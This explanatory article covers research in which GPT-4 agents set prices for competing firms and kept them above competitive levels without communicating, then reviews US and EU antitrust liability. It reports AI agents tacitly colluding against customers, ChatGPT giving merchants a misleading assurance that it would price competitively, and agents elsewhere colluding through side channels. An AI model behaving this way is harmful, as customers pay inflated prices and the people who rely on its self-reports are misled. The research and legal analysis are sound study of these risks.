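# Yannai Gonczarowski on antitrust and regulating autonomous AI pricing agents

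## The pricing experiment and the legal rule on agreements

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set a firm's prices in response to costs, sales and rivals' prices. Sellers on Amazon have used simple versions for years, and airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted tools that use generative AI. Competition authorities worry that such software could learn to raise prices above the competitive level, as a cartel would, without any manager choosing this or anyone designing the software to do it. Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion.

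Yannai Gonczarowski studies questions that involve both economics and computer science. He is the first Harvard faculty member with appointments in both departments, according to the university's profile, *Yannai A. Gonczarowski*. His coauthors on pricing are Sara Fish, of Harvard's engineering school, and Ran Shorrer, an economist at Penn State. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two large language models (LLMs) set the prices of two competing firms. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, take written instructions and produce text. The latest version of the paper, dated August 2026, reports experiments from December 2023 to February 2026.

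### Two sellers, two prompts

Each run of the main experiment simulates a market with two firms over 300 periods. Each firm delegates its pricing to a software agent, here OpenAI's GPT-4, which sets a price every period. A formula calculates each firm's sales and profit from the two prices. Each agent is then shown both prices, but only its own firm's sales and profit.

The agent works from a prompt, the written instructions and information given to the LLM. The prompt contains the cost of a unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and the market history of the last 100 periods. It also contains two short files, "plans" and "insights", that the agent wrote in the previous period, because an LLM otherwise keeps nothing from one call to the next. The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the competitor is also software. The agents can communicate only through the prices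 they set. Fish and colleagues also kept their queries out of the models' training data so that training could not carry messages from one run to another.

They chose GPT-4 after trying five models as a monopolist with no rival. GPT-4 found the profit-maximizing price in all three of its runs and the other four models never did. (Claude 2.1 broke off two of its three runs with a refusal to give advice that might take advantage of consumers.)

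The two prompts in the main experiment, P1 and P2, share most of their text. Both instruct the agent to explore many pricing strategies and, as its top priority, to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". Neither mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. P1 adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead encourages risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

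Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, with both firms using the same one, and averaged the last 50 periods of each run. Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive benchmark (the Bertrand–Nash price), at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price if they competed only once. P1 led to clearly higher prices than P2, in some runs even above the monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' combined profit. Total profits under P1 came close to that maximum. The mean price under P2 was 1.689, a little under halfway from the benchmark of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925.

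Fish and colleagues tested whether P2 agents priced lower because their prompt told them something useful about demand. They asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales, and agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The prompts therefore differ in emphasis but hardly at all in what agents know about demand.

### What a price cut earns

The paper's demand formula makes it possible to see why a seller might leave a high price alone. With a unit cost of 1, firm A sells

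q_A = 100 × e^(4(2 − p_A)) / [e^(4(2 − p_A)) + e^(4(2 − p_B)) + 1]

units per period and earns (p_A − 1) × q_A. The final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Four pairs of prices are enough for the argument.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive benchmark) | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.925 (monopoly price) | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
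| 1.60 | 1.925 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| 1.60 | 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

If both firms charge 1.925 and A cuts its price to 1.60 for one period, A's profit rises by about 7 and B's falls by half. A would make the cut if the firms set prices only once, but B can respond by lowering its own price in the next period. If both firms then charge the competitive benchmark for a single period, A loses more than 11, which exceeds its gain. Two periods in which B only matches 1.60 would also offset the gain. A manager at A who expects either response will not cut the price, and neither will a manager at B who reasons the same way.

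Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other's prices. The rivals sustain these prices with a reward-punishment strategy, charging high prices when a rival does and low prices when a rival cuts its price.

### Evidence on the mechanism

Fish and colleagues first looked for this behavior in the prices by regressing each agent's price on its own and its rival's prices one period earlier, leaving out the first 100 periods. The coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.103 under P1 and 0.022 under P2. So when the rival cuts its price by ten cents, a P1 agent follows on average with a cut of about one cent, and a P2 agent with a cut of about a fifth of a cent. The coefficient on the agent's own last price was 0.484 under P1 and 0.280 under P2, so a response fades over several periods, more slowly under P1.

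The signs of the regression coefficients are consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and the pattern is stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices. But the responses are small. In the worked example, A's price cut of 0.325 would lower B's price by only about 0.03 in the next period, far too little to make the cut unprofitable. The regression averages over ordinary price movements within runs, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a large, sudden cut. It also cannot show what an agent's reasoning assumes about its rival, which matters because in the theory the expectation of punishment keeps prices high.

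Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mention a price war. Of those, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 come from P1 agents. This is weak evidence because so few sentences mention a price war, and because the text an LLM writes need not determine what it does. The researchers therefore devised a test called implantation. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a warning such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", blanked its insights file, and let it choose a price again.

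Over 3,024 such restarts, the normalized price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs. (The normalization removes differences between the three currency scales used in the runs.) The increase was 0.058 in P2 runs and only 0.020 in P1 runs, which suggests that P1 agents were already pricing with some of that caution. When Fish and colleagues blanked the insights in the same way but implanted sentences about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentences matters and not just the blanking. The 0.039 increase is less than a tenth of the distance between the benchmark and the monopoly price, so Fish and colleagues present concern about price wars as one contributing cause.

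### Changing the market and the model

An appendix reports further runs of the experiment under other conditions. Prices stayed supracompetitive when demand fluctuated randomly from period to period, and when one firm sold a better product than the other. The second test had only 12 runs per prompt, and the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

When a P1 agent competed against a P2 agent, both still priced above the benchmark, but the P2 agent undercut the P1 agent and earned more, and the P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent. So a firm with the more cautious prompt is somewhat vulnerable to a bolder rival, though not enough to bring prices down to the competitive level. This mixed pairing matters because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes, studies in this field typically assume identical or nearly identical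 agents in highly stylized markets. In a talk also titled *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) listed another mixed pairing in which prices stayed high: an LLM against an older type of learning algorithm.

Another check fits the textbook account less well. In theory, a firm that cares less about future profit has less to fear from retaliation and should cut its price more readily, and experiments with human subjects have found this effect. Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to tell the agent to prefer earlier profit to later profit, but the mean price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents also mentioned price wars more often in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, draws attention to it. These agents do not seem to be solving the repeated game as a perfectly rational firm would.

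In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran P1 another 21 times on a newer model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, with its reasoning effort set to "high". The mean price was 1.79 (median 1.72) and the mean profit was 27.2. They describe both as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, but the mean price is nearer 70% of the way and the mean profit a little over 40%. The more capable model still priced well above the competitive level, though it earned less profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. They did no matching run with P2, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording.

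The pattern also appeared in repeated auctions where two agents bid for an item they valued equally and the winner paid its own bid. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed the profit from low bids, and 0.6% when it stressed that high bids win more often.

All of these are simple markets with two participants and a fixed length, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge.

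### Why earlier algorithms seemed less of a threat

The experiment uses the same demand model that Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 to show that pricing agents running Q-learning, an older AI technique, can learn to charge prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. A Q-learning agent starts with no knowledge of the market and learns by trial and error what each price earns in each situation. It needs a very large number of trials before its behavior settles. A firm that used one would lose profit during those trials, and competitors could exploit the agent's behavior. Many economists therefore doubted that the result would occur outside a simulation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which builds on the work of Fish and colleagues, names the same two obstacles.

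An LLM's developer has already trained it on a very large body of general text, so a firm that buys access to it needs no further training period for pricing. In the trials with a single seller, GPT-4 started with only the prompt and came close to the best price within 100 periods. Because the same model can handle many kinds of task, a small merchant can have it set prices by writing a paragraph of plain English. There is therefore much less reason to doubt that anyone would use LLMs for pricing than there was with Q-learning.

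### What competition law forbids

An antitrust lawyer would look for an agreement in these runs, and there was none. The central U.S. rule against price-fixing, Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, makes it a felony to enter into a contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Corporations can be fined up to $100 million, and individuals can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. A contract, combination or conspiracy requires at least two parties acting together, and the section does not forbid high prices in themselves. Section 2 covers monopolizing, but when a few sellers share a market, usually none of them is strong enough for it to apply.

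Courts therefore distinguish express collusion, in which rivals agree to keep prices up, from tacit collusion. Judge Richard Posner stated the rule in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), a federal appeals case that did not involve algorithms: "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not." Between 2005 and 2008, four American phone carriers had each raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents, commonly from about 5 cents, while their costs were falling. Customers sued. Their best evidence was an internal email in which a T-Mobile executive called the latest increase "colusive" [sic]. Posner's court ruled for the carriers without a trial because nothing in the email pointed to an agreement.

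Posner's reasons are largely practical. A seller has to charge some price. If it were illegal to follow rivals up to a profitable price, a court would have to decide what the seller should have charged, and antitrust law would become something like the old price regulation of public utilities. A newcomer that charged the going price in a concentrated market would also be breaking the law. Posner also treats fear of retaliation as an ordinary part of business. In his view, a firm that follows a price leader upward because it expects the leader to cut prices otherwise is not conspiring, as long as the firms don't communicate. The GPT-4 agents' plans contain similar warnings about price wars.

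The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argues that tacit collusion should count as a violation. Posner cites him and replies that this is not the law "and probably shouldn't be". Plaintiffs may prove an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but the usual signs, such as market shares that never change or sellers that forgo profitable price cuts, are as consistent with tacit collusion as with an agreement.

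European law is a little broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by associations of firms, and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Commission explains in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that an agreement requires a "concurrence of wills". In a concerted practice, firms don't reach that point but "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". They must still have concerted with each other in some way, and their conduct on the market must follow from it. Tacit collusion has therefore generally been lawful in Europe too. According to Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange*, a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do but may not have direct or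 indirect contact with them to coordinate. The only information the agents in the experiment had about each other was their posted prices, which any shopper can see in most retail markets.

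## What Gonczarowski and his coauthors conclude for competition law

Two firms whose agents behaved like those in the experiment would probably have broken no law in the United States or Europe, and the researchers do not argue otherwise. On a slide for an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues labeled explicit algorithmic collusion, in which people use software to carry out a price-fixing deal, "feasible, enforceable", and autonomous algorithmic collusion "unclear if feasible/enforceable". They also quoted Posner on the need for an agreement.

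Gonczarowski and his coauthors use "collusion" in a broad economic sense taken from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn (2024), who think it is too early to define the term precisely. In that sense, a market can be collusive even if nobody in it has done anything illegal.

### Merchants in good faith

The researchers make their main legal point with an imagined merchant who wants an LLM to set prices and does not intend to price noncompetitively. In the version Fish and colleagues published in August 2026, the merchant, as a precaution, asks the LLM whether it might collude, and the LLM answers that it would not. Other merchants do the same, and each then delegates its pricing. Although every merchant acted in good faith, the agents may keep prices high at consumers' expense, as they did in the experiment.

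The March 2024 version of the paper gives a fuller account, in which the merchants already use LLMs for many everyday decisions. Each merchant explains its market to the model and asks for high long-run revenue, without suggesting collusion. The merchants don't know how LLMs work and have no reason to suspect one of anticompetitive behavior. The researchers wrote that "there would be no red flags whatsoever".

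Gonczarowski and his coauthors do not go through the elements of an antitrust claim, but it is fairly easy to infer what a plaintiff would lack. The merchants never communicated, so there is no agreement. They told their agents only to earn as much as possible in the long run. Any owner might say the same to a human pricing manager, so the instruction is not evidence of intent to collude. The merchants also don't know what their agents are doing. The 2024 version quotes the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that autonomous collusion "may be very difficult to prosecute" because a business may be unaware of the strategy its algorithm has learned. Internal warning signs would be missing too, because nobody understands how the merchants' agents are pricing, whereas the T-Mobile executive who called a price increase "colusive" understood how the carriers were pricing.

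A merchant could even follow legal advice and still end up charging higher prices. Fish and colleagues cite the law firm Winston & Strawn, which advised companies in 2023 not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. The agents in the experiment had no information about each other's software, and prices still rose.

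In 2024 the researchers expected merchants to behave like this "in the near future". They now cite deployments of generative AI pricing at airlines and at Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. These are large companies, though, rather than shopkeepers consulting a chatbot. Better evidence about small sellers comes from the Amazon listings that Fish and colleagues showed in their talk. In January 2024 some products were on sale under LLM-written titles, including refusal messages that the sellers had evidently not read. Sellers who publish product titles without reading them might well leave prices unchecked too.

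The researchers' evidence for the LLM's reassurance consists of single exchanges with ChatGPT, which they reproduce as illustrations. In October 2024, ChatGPT refused to help the user collude, said that setting prices in collaboration with competitors is illegal in many places, and offered help with setting "fair and competitive prices independently". The researchers suggest viewing the mismatch between this answer and the agents' behavior as sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. But much of the answer was accurate, since the GPT-4 agents never collaborated with a competitor in the sense that the law forbids. The promise of competitive prices was misleading, and a merchant without legal training would probably not distinguish it from the accurate parts.

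Asking the model is also a poor safeguard because its answer may be unreliable. The researchers did not ask their agents to describe their own strategies because Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had found LLMs unreliable at saying how they would behave in different circumstances. A merchant who asks a model about collusion is asking for much the same kind of self-report.

The merchants' good faith is most plausible when they first adopt the software. After some months, each will have seen its own margins and perhaps a rival's prices staying high alongside its own, and a merchant who then changes nothing is less clearly innocent. Warnings have also become easier to find. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that independent decision-makers who rely on the same model might create risks for a whole system, with banks as its example, but few merchants would have read it. By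 2026 the researchers could quote Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the U.S. Justice Department, telling companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### What a prompt can prove

Fish and colleagues' second conclusion is that innocuous phrases in a prompt can greatly increase or reduce collusive-like behavior. P1 and P2 both look harmless, yet P1 led to clearly higher prices. The researchers also describe LLMs as randomized black boxes whose "intentions" are largely opaque even to their developers. In their view, this opacity and the sensitivity to wording together create "an array of new challenges for antitrust regulators". They do not discuss what a court should infer from a prompt, so the argument that follows is an inference from their results.

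Suppose a firm's prices are high and its prompt is P1. The firm may simply have written a sensible-sounding instruction about protecting profitability, or it may have tried twenty prompts in a simulation and kept the one that produced the highest prices. The prompt would be identical in both cases, so only records of the firm's testing could show which happened. The prompt alone also can't establish what the agent would do, because LLMs are partly random and the same prompt led to different prices in different runs.

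Even proof of intent might not help a plaintiff much. A prompt that openly told the agent to match a rival's high prices and punish its price cuts would show that the firm wanted tacit collusion, but under Posner's rule tacit collusion is lawful even when it is deliberate. The prompt would matter if there were also evidence of an agreement, for instance if two competitors had discussed which wording to use.

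The researchers' claim about opacity is stronger for the size of a prompt's effect than for its direction. Someone comparing P1 and P2 could have guessed which would lead to lower prices, and could as easily have guessed which auction prompt would lead to lower bids. It would have been much harder to guess that P1 would bring total profits close to the monopoly level, or that P2's hint about undercutting would still leave prices above the competitive benchmark. Telling agents to prefer earlier profit, which in theory should lower prices, had almost no effect. A merchant is in a worse position than the researchers because it typically writes one prompt and has nothing to compare the result with.

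### What an agent's plans can prove

The agents' written plans seem more promising as evidence. A human manager may leave no record of why a price stayed high, but these agents wrote an explanation every period. Fish and colleagues note that researchers can inspect some of an LLM's reasoning in ways they can't with human subjects. They sorted the sentences in the plans by meaning and found that P1 agents wrote more about sustaining price levels and reacting to the competitor, while P2 agents wrote more about undercutting and exploring.

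They are cautious about trusting such text. They cite four studies on the dangers of taking an AI's stated explanations at face value, and because of those dangers they checked the plans by implantation, which means replacing an agent's plans and letting it set the price again. Their April 2025 talk included an example of how unreliable the records can be. In an early test in 2023, a GPT-4 agent noted that it sold more and earned more when it charged less than its competitor, then trailed off into fragments of code and a made-up error message.

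A court that wanted to use a firm's logs could ask an expert to repeat the implantation test, though the researchers don't propose this. It would be hard to do, because the firm would have to have kept the prompts, plans and market history, and the expert would need access to the same version of the model. The result would also be an average over many restarts, so it could not show why the firm charged a particular price on a particular day.

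The agents' plans also contain an ordinary and lawful business reason for high prices, which is to avoid a price war. The researchers compare their agents with the human managers studied by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that managers with high cognitive skills favored keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favored undercutting and got into more price wars. A plan that reads like a capable manager's thinking can help explain a high price, but it gives a court little reason to find an agreement. The T-Mobile email was not enough to prove an agreement, even though it was more incriminating than anything the researchers quote from their agents.

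Logs would be more useful if they recorded messages between competing agents. The researchers ruled out such messages in their experiments, but they point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which LLMs had other means of communicating and used them to collude. They conclude that the effects they found might be stronger in real markets. A plaintiff would also have an easier case in a market where agents exchange messages, because courts infer agreements from that kind of evidence.

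### Antitrust cases as training data

Nobody knows what in GPT-4's training leads it to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues consider the question hard because computer scientists cannot yet trace a model's output precisely to particular training documents. They raise the possibility that LLMs learn anticompetitive pricing from public documents about antitrust, such as those on the website of the Federal Trade Commission, a U.S. competition agency. A complaint against a cartel, for example, can describe in some detail how rivals kept their prices up.

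If this is even partly right, they argue, it could create a feedback loop in which antitrust cases "inadvertently" make autonomous collusion more common. Enforcers would bring more cases, some of them about LLM pricing agents, and publish more documents. Developers would train the next models on those documents, making the models more inclined to price anticompetitively.

The researchers offer this as a conditional warning and report no test of it. The implantation results support it slightly, since agents whose prompts included a warning about price wars did raise their prices. But a sentence in a prompt is very different from one document in an enormous body of training text. Antitrust documents also say that price-fixing is illegal, and ChatGPT's replies suggest that models learn that too. The runs with GPT-5.2 don't show a growing tendency either, since it earned less than GPT-4 had,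 though the two models differ in so many ways that the comparison is poor evidence about the effect of training documents.

Training a developer's models on queries from firms' pricing agents might also connect competitors more directly, since information could pass from one firm's agent to another's. The researchers kept their own queries out of training, and they leave open whether the concern is justified in practice.

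### From a "critical need for regulation" to open questions

The researchers have added to their findings since 2024, but they have become more reserved about policy. The two versions of the paper compare as follows.

| Subject | March 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A "critical need for regulation" | "Unique challenges to any future regulation" |
| Wording of prompts | Asks whether certain terms should be mandatory or forbidden | Drops the question |
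| Best practices for firms | Asks what they are | Asks what they are |
| Monitoring of pricing algorithms | Asks how firms should do it | Asks how firms should do it |
| Wider policy | Expects regulation and enforcement to become "even more challenging" | Asks what generative AI implies for policy |

In 2024, Fish and colleagues thought that regulation was necessary. In 2026, they take no position on whether there should be any, but say that any attempt to regulate will face particular difficulties. They still mention the difficulty of regulating LLM instructions but no longer ask about mandatory or forbidden phrases. Their results suggest that a required phrase would be at best a partial remedy, because P2 contained a reminder about lower prices and still led to supracompetitive ones. They were already asking about best practices and monitoring in 2024.

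The change seems to have come in stages. The shorter merchant story includes the ChatGPT reply from October 2024, so the researchers revised that passage that month or later. In the April 2025 talk, they presented enforcement against autonomous collusion as unsettled and noted that algorithmic pricing could benefit consumers by making markets more efficient. They still said in that talk that a prompt's wording "may increase collusion", whereas in the 2026 abstract they refer to the "degree of supracompetitive pricing". In the paper, they give no reason for the change.

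In June 2025 the three also wrote about AI agents more generally in *Navigating the Space Between Collision and Collusion in an Economy of AI Agents*. The article appeared in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of TechREG Chronicle, which the media company PYMNTS publishes. They argue that as people delegate more tasks to increasingly autonomous agents, the agents will inevitably interact, so one must ask whether the whole system of agents serves society's goals as well as whether each agent pursues its own user's goals. Agents need to coordinate to collaborate effectively, but in some settings coordination does harm.

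If two delivery companies share a loading bay, for example, their agents should coordinate so that the trucks don't arrive at the same time. If the same agents coordinated on delivery charges, the companies would gain and their customers would pay more. The pricing experiment belongs with the second case. Under P1 each agent served its own firm very well, so a firm that checked only whether its agent was following instructions would have found nothing wrong. The harm fell on customers, whose interests neither agent was instructed to consider.

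The researchers have presented the pricing work to competition officials, including at a European Commission seminar series on cartels. But the 2026 paper does not call for regulators to audit pricing agents or conduct a particular study, and its question about monitoring is about what firms should do. The case for audits is an inference from the researchers' methods. They agree with Jackson and colleagues (2025) that it makes sense to evaluate AI by its behavior, because its code and training are complex and often proprietary. An outside auditor would have the same reason to run experiments on a pricing agent instead of relying on its prompt or its description of itself.

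## Who is liable when pricing agents collude without being told to?

### The case for a gap in the law

Many legal scholars think customers who had paid the prices in the experiment would have nobody to sue, because each firm chose its own agent and agreed on nothing with its rival. In *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, a note in the NYU Law Review, Chen (2026) traces much of this literature to a 2016 book by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In one of their scenarios, the "digital eye", self-learning programs arrive at high prices without human help. Ezrachi and Stucke regard this as tacit collusion that antitrust law cannot reach, and want regulators to adapt.

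The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition" even without an agreement, so some scholars expect it to fill the gap. Two rulings that the economic analyst Meher Sethi discusses in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) suggest that it would not help much. In one of them, *Ethyl* (1984), a federal appeals court held that conduct short of a tacit agreement is unfair only if it shows some sign of oppressiveness, such as anticompetitive intent.

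The other ruling concerns Project Nessie, an Amazon program that the commission says predicted whether other online stores would follow a price increase. Amazon allegedly raised the price if they were likely to follow and reversed the increase if they didn't, earning over $1 billion in net profit from 2016 to 2018. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024 because the commission had alleged anticompetitive intent. A plaintiff would find no comparable plan if a merchant had only asked an LLM for long-run profit.

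However, the gap is still partly a forecast. Sethi points out that scholars are predicting how courts would treat self-taught agents rather than describing past rulings.

### The case that existing law is enough

Sethi argues that the Sherman Act already covers such agents. The argument starts with why courts tolerate tacit collusion among people. Sethi doesn't think it is because the firms act separately. Posner himself wrote in 1969, long before the text-messaging case, that tacit collusion is a kind of joint action. He compared it to a newspaper advertisement offering a reward for a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without saying anything. A seller that cuts output to raise the price makes a similar offer, and its rivals accept by cutting theirs.

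According to Sethi, courts tolerate this because a ban would do more harm than good. To enforce one, a court would have to either set prices itself, which Posner warned against, or forbid sellers to publish them, which would damage ordinary markets too. When plaintiffs accused four gas stations on Martha's Vineyard of fixing prices, the stations asked whether they should "not post their prices". Collusion is also hard to prove. Sellers may all raise their prices because a raw material has become more expensive, and a court cannot directly observe managers' reasons.

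Where neither difficulty arises, courts have found unlawful agreements even when nobody exchanged promises. At a private dinner, a Washington realtor told competitors that he was raising his commission from six to seven percent and didn't care what they did. Several of them followed. The announcement gave consumers no useful information, and a court could forbid such announcements without interfering with ordinary pricing. Lawyers call this a tacit agreement, which is unlawful, unlike tacit collusion. In a tacit agreement, as Sethi explains it, the firms coordinate through some inefficient step that they could have avoided.

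Sethi then argues that deploying a collusive algorithm is also such a step. To solve the problem of proof, an expert can run a copy of the algorithm in a simulated market, force one side to cut its price and see whether the algorithm punishes the cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning. If the test showed a reward-punishment strategy, the firm would have to justify its algorithm, and it would rarely succeed. To solve the problem of remedy, a court can order the firm to retrain or delete the algorithm without setting any prices. Sethi would not require proof of intent. Firms are already liable for their employees' actions, and liability for their pricing agents would give them a reason to check those agents.

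Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, took the opposing view in 2017 and suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". By her reasoning, if Bob may legally watch a rival's prices and follow them upward, so may a program. Sethi answers that a court can inspect and replace a program in ways that it can't with Bob's judgment.

That answer works well for a fixed rule such as "match the cheapest competitor", but less well for an LLM. Sethi assumes that the features that make an algorithm collusive are separate from those that make it useful. But an LLM's reluctance to start a price war may come from the same general business knowledge that lets it set prices competently. Sethi's proposed test may also miss LLM agents that charge far more than the competitive price, because they may respond too weakly to price cuts. In the experiment by Fish and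 colleagues, a P1 agent answered a ten-cent price cut with a cut of about one cent on average. Such an agent might pass the test, but this is uncertain because the researchers did not force a large cut on their agents and watch the response.

### Hub-and-spoke cases

Plaintiffs have done better where competitors share one pricing program. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The hub is a company that deals with several competitors, called the spokes. A price-fixing conspiracy also requires a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. The hub's separate contracts with them are not enough.

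A court can infer the rim without evidence that the competitors spoke to each other. In the leading case, *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema company wrote to film distributors demanding higher ticket prices at other cinemas. The letter listed all the recipients, so each distributor knew its competitors had received the same demand. No distributor had a reason to comply alone, but all would gain if they all complied. They complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy.

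Judges have looked for something similar in cases about pricing software. RealPage sells landlords a program that recommends rents. In 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants' claims go ahead, mainly because each landlord had supplied confidential data knowing that its competitors were doing the same. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for Cendyn and the hotels that used its pricing program. The hotels had bought their licenses separately, the program did not pool their confidential data, and they could reject its recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

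Herbert Hovenkamp, coauthor of a major antitrust treatise, thinks the *Gibson* decision was wrong. In a 2026 newsletter post, he argues that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it. If a software company only collects and returns market data, it is running an information exchange, which is often lawful. If each customer also commits to charging the recommended price, the company is managing a cartel, even if the customers never speak to one another. The hotels made no such commitment, but they accepted most recommendations, and the program had an "autopilot" setting that applied its prices automatically.

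Hovenkamp also believes that existing law can handle algorithms, but he would not go nearly as far as Sethi. Algorithmic collusion, he writes, "requires human participation as well", and liability depends on what the people agreed to do. That seems to excuse merchants who deployed separate agents in good faith. A reader commented on the post that companies might tell their agents only to maximize profit, and the agents might then learn to avoid price competition. The reader asked whether the law covers this, and whether it should.

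GPT-4 set both firms' prices in the experiment, but it was unlike a hub in that it answered each firm's requests separately and neither firm was relying on the other to use the same model. A company like RealPage also serves customers who compete with one another, so it can make its product more attractive by raising their combined profit, a motive that a general AI developer mostly lacks.

Sethi would let courts infer a rim from prices alone, using a test by the economist Joseph Harrington. If subscribers' average price rises as more firms in a market subscribe, after allowing for costs and other outside influences, the test treats the software company as coordinating them. Sethi cites a study of German gas stations with one nearby competitor. It found that pricing software had no effect on prices when only one of the two stations adopted it, but margins rose 29% when both did.

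The LLM experiment gives some reason to doubt Sethi's view that only coordination by the software company can produce this pattern. Two GPT-4 agents kept prices high without anyone coordinating them. Average prices might therefore rise as more sellers adopted GPT-4, even if OpenAI did nothing but sell access to it.

### What the Justice Department has said

The speech that Fish and colleagues quote is also mostly about shared software. Glad gave it, under the title *Old Crime, New Code*, to antitrust lawyers in San Francisco on May 14, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Collusion by Code* (2026) calls it one of the most detailed speeches a senior department official has given on the subject. Glad called the rim "the hinge" of these cases, whether the hub is a spreadsheet or an LLM. In his main example, two competitors feed confidential data into the same model and follow its recommendations. He said prosecutors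 might not need to look further if each competitor understood that its data would shape the other's prices.

Glad argued that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the ...". A company can't escape liability by having a model design its pricing rule, by sending an AI agent to coordinate with a competitor's agent, or by getting its lawyers' approval. The government must prove that the conduct was intentional, but not that the defendant knew it was a crime.

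This is strict, but it still requires an agreement. Glad asked whether someone "knowingly used a system" to do what they could not lawfully do directly, and firms can lawfully collude tacitly when they act directly. He also said he was not previewing a theory for bringing charges.

"The model did it" comes from the part of Glad's speech about compliance, where he told companies to find out which pricing tools they use, what data goes in and where the results go. Fish and colleagues quote him accurately and fairly to show why it matters that LLMs are hard to understand. Glad was not saying that separately deployed agents break the law, and he did not mention their paper.

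His advice follows guidelines from November 2024, under which prosecutors ask whether a company has assessed the antitrust risks of its AI and pricing software. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that lawyers had wondered whether the Trump administration would keep these guidelines, and takes the speech as confirmation that it has.

### Suing the firm, the developer or the vendor

Under current law, a plaintiff suing a firm that deployed its own agent would have to prove that the firm had agreed with a competitor. High prices at both firms would not be enough without other evidence, such as messages in which the two discussed how to set up their agents. If a court accepted Sethi's theory, results from a simulation could replace such messages, and the firm's good faith would be no defense. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would have to prove the agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

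A case against the model's developer would be harder still. The developer has an agreement with each firm, but the *Gibson* court held that a software license of this kind does not in itself restrain trade. A plaintiff would have to show that the developer had helped competitors coordinate. Glad said that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, so a model could become a hub if competitors fed it confidential data and knew it would learn from that data. High prices alone would not prove that this had happened, since Fish and colleagues kept their queries out of training and prices still rose. According to Chen, some scholars would extend liability to the designers of collusive algorithms, but that would expand the law considerably.

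A vendor that serves several competitors is the most realistic target. The plaintiff would have to show that the customers knew their confidential data would help set one another's prices, or that they had committed to following the vendor's recommendations. Even a suit against such a vendor can fail. In *Mach v. Yardi* (2025), a California judge ruled for another rent-software company before trial because the company's source code did not prove that landlords' confidential information had passed between them.

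Sethi thinks courts give too much weight to confidential data. A vendor could raise every customer's price in small steps until profits stopped growing, tracking each customer's sales without combining the data. A start-up that built a pricing service on GPT-4 and sold it to every shop in a town would be in the same position as that vendor, and might face claims that OpenAI would not.

### New statutes and proposals

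California amended its antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. Hovenkamp quotes a provision that bars distributing "a common pricing algorithm" if the distributor "coerces another person" to adopt a recommended price. He reports that plaintiffs or enforcers have already used the new law against software that recommends fuel prices and can send them directly to the pumps.

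Hovenkamp also believes the provision would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That is doubtful, because a plaintiff would have to prove coercion and the hotels were free to reject the recommendations. The provision would do even less about the agents in the experiment. Two firms that used GPT-4 might have a common algorithm, but nobody coerced either of them.

Other states and cities have had trouble deciding which pricing tools their laws should cover. RealPage sued over a New York law on algorithmic collusion, arguing that it could apply to a landlord who sets rents with Microsoft Excel.

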